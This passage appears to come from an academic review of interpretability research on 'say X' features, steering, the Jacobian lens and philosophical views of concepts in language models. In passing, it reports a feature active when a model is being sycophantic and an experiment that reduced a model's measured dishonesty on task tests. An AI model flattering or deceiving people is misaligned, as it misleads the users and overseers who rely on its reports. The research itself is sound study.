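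Their features were not specifically "say X" features, which have a more direct route to the output and may be easier to steer, but the warning about method still applies. When researchers use steering to check automatically generated labels, the check becomes much easier to pass if they also search for the layer and strength that produce the expected word. Choosing the settings on some prompts and testing on others would avoid this.

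### When activity and effect disagree

Researchers usually choose which features to steer by looking at when they are active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why that can select the wrong ones. Let $F(h)$ be the log-probability of an answer, given the model's activity $h$. For a small change $\Delta$,

$$F(h+\Delta)-F(h)\approx \Delta\cdot\nabla F(h)$$

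where $\nabla F$ is the gradient, the rate at which the answer responds to a change in each direction. Switching off a feature with activation $a$ and decoder $d$ means $\Delta=-a\,d$. The effect thus depends on the gradient along $d$, and watching the feature's activation on ordinary text doesn't reveal it.

Suppose the activity on ordinary prompts never varies along some direction $\zeta$. Adding $\zeta\cdot(h-h_1)$ to $F$, where $h_1$ is the activity on one of those prompts, leaves the output on every ordinary prompt unchanged. But the effect of steering by $\varepsilon d$ changes by $\varepsilon\,d\cdot\zeta$, which can have any size and either sign. Two models could therefore match on all the observational data and respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

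In the authors' tests, almost all of a typical steering push lay outside the directions the prompts covered. This is partly because each group had at most eleven prompts, which can cover no more than ten directions. More prompts would cover more directions, but the activity has thousands of dimensions.

Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B continues with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. One discovery method selected 39 features for the task. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Switching off the 23rd changed the model's activity less, but raised the probability to 40.3%. So the 23rd feature had been lowering the probability of "Turkish" on this prompt. Someone who named it "say Turkish" because it helped to predict the answer would have had the direction of its effect wrong. Guo and colleagues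 picked the example after seeing their overall results, and it was the only one that met their criteria.

The overall results depend less on selection. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, the gradient correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the answer's log-probability in 91% to 97% of cases where there was an effect. A linear probe, fitted to how activity and output vary together, was right in only 17% to 35%. That is worse than guessing, possibly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when a feature is active elsewhere, which counts as wrong in all of these cases.

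The finding affects some "say X" labels more than others. Neuronpedia's "say 8" came from the tokens that followed the feature's peaks, which is the kind of observational evidence Guo and colleagues criticise. A logit lens label uses the model's weights, so it describes the feature's direct effect on the output but not its effect through later layers. The gradient on a particular prompt also includes the response of later layers, and one backward pass calculates it for every feature. It predicts the effects of small steering steps closely and those of larger steps less well, so a strong push like those in the Dallas and rabbit experiments still has to be tested on the model itself.

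## Whether readiness to say a word can count as a concept

Suppose steering, ablation and the gradient all show that a feature promotes "Austin". Two people could accept these results and still disagree about whether the feature carries a concept, because they mean different things by a "concept" in a language model.

One view, which we can call the output view, is that "say X" features prepare the model to say a word and have no meaning of their own. Another, the shared-use view, is that readiness to say a word is good evidence of a concept if the model also uses the same representation in other computations. A third view, holism, is that no feature has a meaning apart from its relations to other features.

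### Dispositions without concepts

The output view is most convincing if we use "representation" in a strict sense. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word only for internal entities that stand for something else, such as Paris, cats or happiness, and not for just any pattern of activity. By that standard, a feature that raises the logit of "Austin" would count as a representation only if it also stood for the city.

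Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, cites Chalmers's observation that many dictionary features don't correspond to meaningful units in the philosopher's sense. Some track syntax or the form of a word. Others track a property of the model itself, such as one that is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so this feature may mark only a disposition to flatter. A "say Austin" feature could likewise mark only a disposition to produce the word "Austin".

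Chalmers allows that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a goal, in a broad sense of these terms that doesn't require a mind. So the claim that language models have no minds isn't enough on its own to support the output view.

He also points out that we can infer little from an active concept. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either one could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. The same is true of "say X" features. On the prompt "Many people wrongly think the capital of Australia is", a "say Sydney" feature might well be active, but that wouldn't show that the model takes Sydney to be the capital. This limit would apply even to a feature that passed every test for a concept.

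### Nine as an answer and nine as a step

An example from arithmetic is a problem for the output view. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying 9, so someone who saw them on a simpler prompt might label them "say 9". Here the right answer is 27, and the same features supply 9 as an intermediate step.

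One vector can do both because a feature's decoder $d$ can point towards the unembedding vector $u_9$ and the encoder of a later feature at once.

A defender of the output view could reply that the two jobs use different parts of the decoder:

$$d = d_{\text{say}} + d_{\text{rest}}, \qquad d_{\text{say}} = \frac{d\cdot u_9}{\lVert u_9\rVert^2}\,u_9$$

If the multiplication uses only $d_{\text{rest}}$, readiness to say "9" is a by-product. If removing $d_{\text{say}}$ stops the model from getting 27, the component that prepares it to say "9" is also part of the calculation.

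### Directions defined by what the model might say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a test much like this one, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used directions in the residual stream instead of dictionary features. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer:

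$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad v_X=J_\ell^{\top}u_X$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Query Lens uses a similar derivative, but the J-lens averages it over positions and a thousand samples of text. So $v_X$ is the direction that, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to say X now or later.

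Every J-lens vector is thus a "say X" direction by construction. If the output view were right about all such directions, changing one should affect whether the model says X and little else.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each of two J-lens vectors the model's activity contained, then swapped the two amounts without changing the part of the activity at right angles to both vectors. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-lens readout of the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The table shows the results of this swap and some others.

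| Task | Swap | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Give the number of characters in a line | forties for sixties | 46 | 65 |
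| Give the first letter of that number | forties for sixties | F | S |
| Continue the text with lines of the same width | forties for sixties | line breaks in about the right place | no change |

The first-letter task is especially hard to reconcile with the output view. The model never has to say a number in this task, yet number words appear in the readout at more positions than when it does have to say one, and changing those words changes the letter it answers with.

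Across 50 factual questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping that step led to the answer that fit the new step in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in layers about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". This counts against the explanation that the swap works because the vector for "spider" already contains some "8".

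### Which part of a representation does the work

The experiment closest to splitting $d$ used representations that didn't come from the J-lens. For each middle step, such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the middle steps. They split the result into a combination of at most 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

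Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the J-lens part was held fixed. So most of the representation's causal effect went through the small part that is ready for speech. This is strong evidence against the idea that readiness to speak is always a by-product.

Some evidence comes from an experiment in which training a model's answers to a question also changed its behavior when nobody asked the question. Gurnee and colleagues took transcripts of Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, added a question asking it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflection. Its average dishonesty score then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on tests that didn't ask it to reflect. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but didn't change the original model's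 score. On a second test, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

The evidence only partly supports the shared-use view. "Spanish" was in the readout about equally often whether or not the task depended on it, so readiness to say a word doesn't show that the model is using it. The model also kept writing Spanish after the swap and still detected a French sentence in the passage, so it must also represent the language in some other form. An inactive "say Spanish" feature therefore would not show that the model lacks this information.

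Swaps also often fail. Gurnee and colleagues tried the same exchange on different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 trials gave the expected answer, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The poor result for number words weakens the case for treating the 9 in the code example as a J-lens "nine". The model may calculate with small numbers in another format, or the J-lens vectors may not match the format it uses. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout did show 21, 42 and 49 in the order the calculation requires, and separate interventions confirmed that order.

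### The last layers, and what critics add

The output view looks right for the final layers. In one experiment, the model had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". At the fragment "ook", the J-lens gave "orange" across a range of layers and then "edly" near the end. The string "edly" has no meaning of its own, and the model was about to write it.

Gurnee and colleagues call the last few layers "motor" layers and the long middle stretch the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that conscious information is held in a workspace shared by many brain processes. In Sonnet 4.5, the workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. They admit that they drew the late boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition of the difference between the two kinds of layer. Upcoming tokens also sometimes appear in the middle layers.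 A researcher therefore can't tell from its layer alone whether a "say X" feature carries a concept.

Their results also don't automatically apply to dictionary features, since only a small fraction of the sparse autoencoder features they examined had decoders aligned with the J-lens vectors. A researcher could check a given "say X" feature for this alignment, but in the last layers the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely, so alignment there would add little to the claim that the feature promotes X.

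Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a reply from two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. They describe the finding as a "reportable subframe" in the intermediate layers. They discussed the work with one of its researchers before publication, and the paper changed partly in response to their queries. Their question is about consciousness, which is a separate matter from concepts. A model could use the concept of a spider to work out how many legs it has, whether or not the model has a conscious workspace.

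Chalmers's distinction between concepts and propositions is more relevant here. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these are connected. The J-lens could give the same list whether a model represents a spider as having eight legs or as not having them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit.

### Concepts that no single token names

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that are single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should represent the concept of a black hole. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token alone doesn't distinguish a black hole from black coffee.

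Their method, Concept Lens, first uses such fragments and the prompt to generate candidate phrases. It then prompts the model to remember each phrase and records the model's activity as it reads an unrelated sentence about Paris. Subtracting the activity common to all phrases gives each phrase's representation. The method scores a phrase by comparing this representation with the model's activity in the original prompt, so a phrase doesn't score well merely because it is easy to generate.

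Across 2,400 prompts and five open models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten in at least one of the middle layers 36.6% of the time, or 54.5% when another token-level lens supplied the fragments. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, which means that many of the failures occurred because the phrase was missing from the candidates. Swapping the representations of phrases also moved the models' answers in the expected direction.

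Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping a direction for "Tchaikovsky" with one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first fragments, "tch" and "beeth", did not. They had built the whole-name directions from the model's activity just before each name was due. These are still directions for saying something, so the result supports the shared-use view, but for the whole name rather than the next token. A "say X" label based on one token can therefore be both too narrow and too broad for a concept. For the concept of a black hole, "say black" leaves out "hole" and also covers black coffee.

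### Meaning as a place in a network

Holism takes the problem further, because it denies that any feature could have meaning on its own. Grindrod defends a holist account of how language models capture meaning, though he says holism needn't be the right theory of meaning in general.

His argument starts from the vectors that models use for words. Words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, and the same words can be neighbours in two models whose vectors are quite different. He thinks the vectors capture this network of similarities. Sparse dictionaries seem to offer a rival account in which features are the basic parts of meaning. The meaning of "king" might then consist of features for being royal, male and a leader.

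Grindrod rejects this rival account. Rebuilding a vector from features doesn't prove that the features are parts of its meaning. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, you could rebuild many words from shared strips, but the strips would mean nothing. Among the features active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, he found that one for forms of "grow" carried most of the meaning by itself. He also takes absorption as a sign that training for sparsity doesn't find the basic parts of meaning.

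He still treats features as meaningful units on the same level as words, with places in the same network. This depends on features being countable. Between any two directions there is a third, but he doubts that there is a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning. He also notes that the way researchers make dictionaries suggests the opposite of holism, because it produces a flat list of features, each with its own label.

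The J-lens provides some evidence for a holist reading. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words filled the readout, including some that hadn't yet appeared in the list. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category through the words that belong to it. If so, activity on "whale" is part of the representation of animals in general, and someone who looked only at the "whale" vector would mistake it for a thought about whales.

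The swaps are less favourable to holism. Exchanging single J-lens vectors changed the answer in 60% of the 90 questions about a middle step, and exchanging combinations of up to 25 changed it in 61%, so changing a whole neighbourhood of words was hardly better than changing one. A holist could reply that related vectors overlap, so changing "France" also shifts its neighbours a little, and that later layers give the vector its meaning by how they use it. That reply is reasonable, but it makes holism harder to test.

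### Where the positions would disagree

All three positions can accept that a feature promotes X, and the multilingual "say large" features and planned rhyme words don't settle the matter either, since in both cases the model does go on to say a related word. The positions differ more clearly on these experiments:

| Experiment | Output view | Shared-use view | Holism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In "(4 + 5) * 3", replace the features for 4 + 5 with those for 4 + 6 and block their direct effect on the logits | still 27 | 30 | 30, if the later steps treat the new features as a 10 |
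| Compare two features that promote "capital", one close to features for money and one close to features for cities | the same role | different concepts if they affect different questions | different meanings because of their neighbours |
| Retrain the dictionary and find a feature that promotes other tokens but has the same neighbours | a different role | a new test for each use | much the same meaning |

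The first experiment would distinguish the output view from the other two. The swap from Austin to Sacramento could do the same for late "say X" features, if the researcher blocks the direct effect there too.

Holism and the shared-use view disagree about absorbed features. A holist would count the merged Austin feature's closeness to "capital city" as part of what the feature means. On the shared-use view, that closeness would matter only if removing the feature made the model worse at questions that depend on Austin being a capital.
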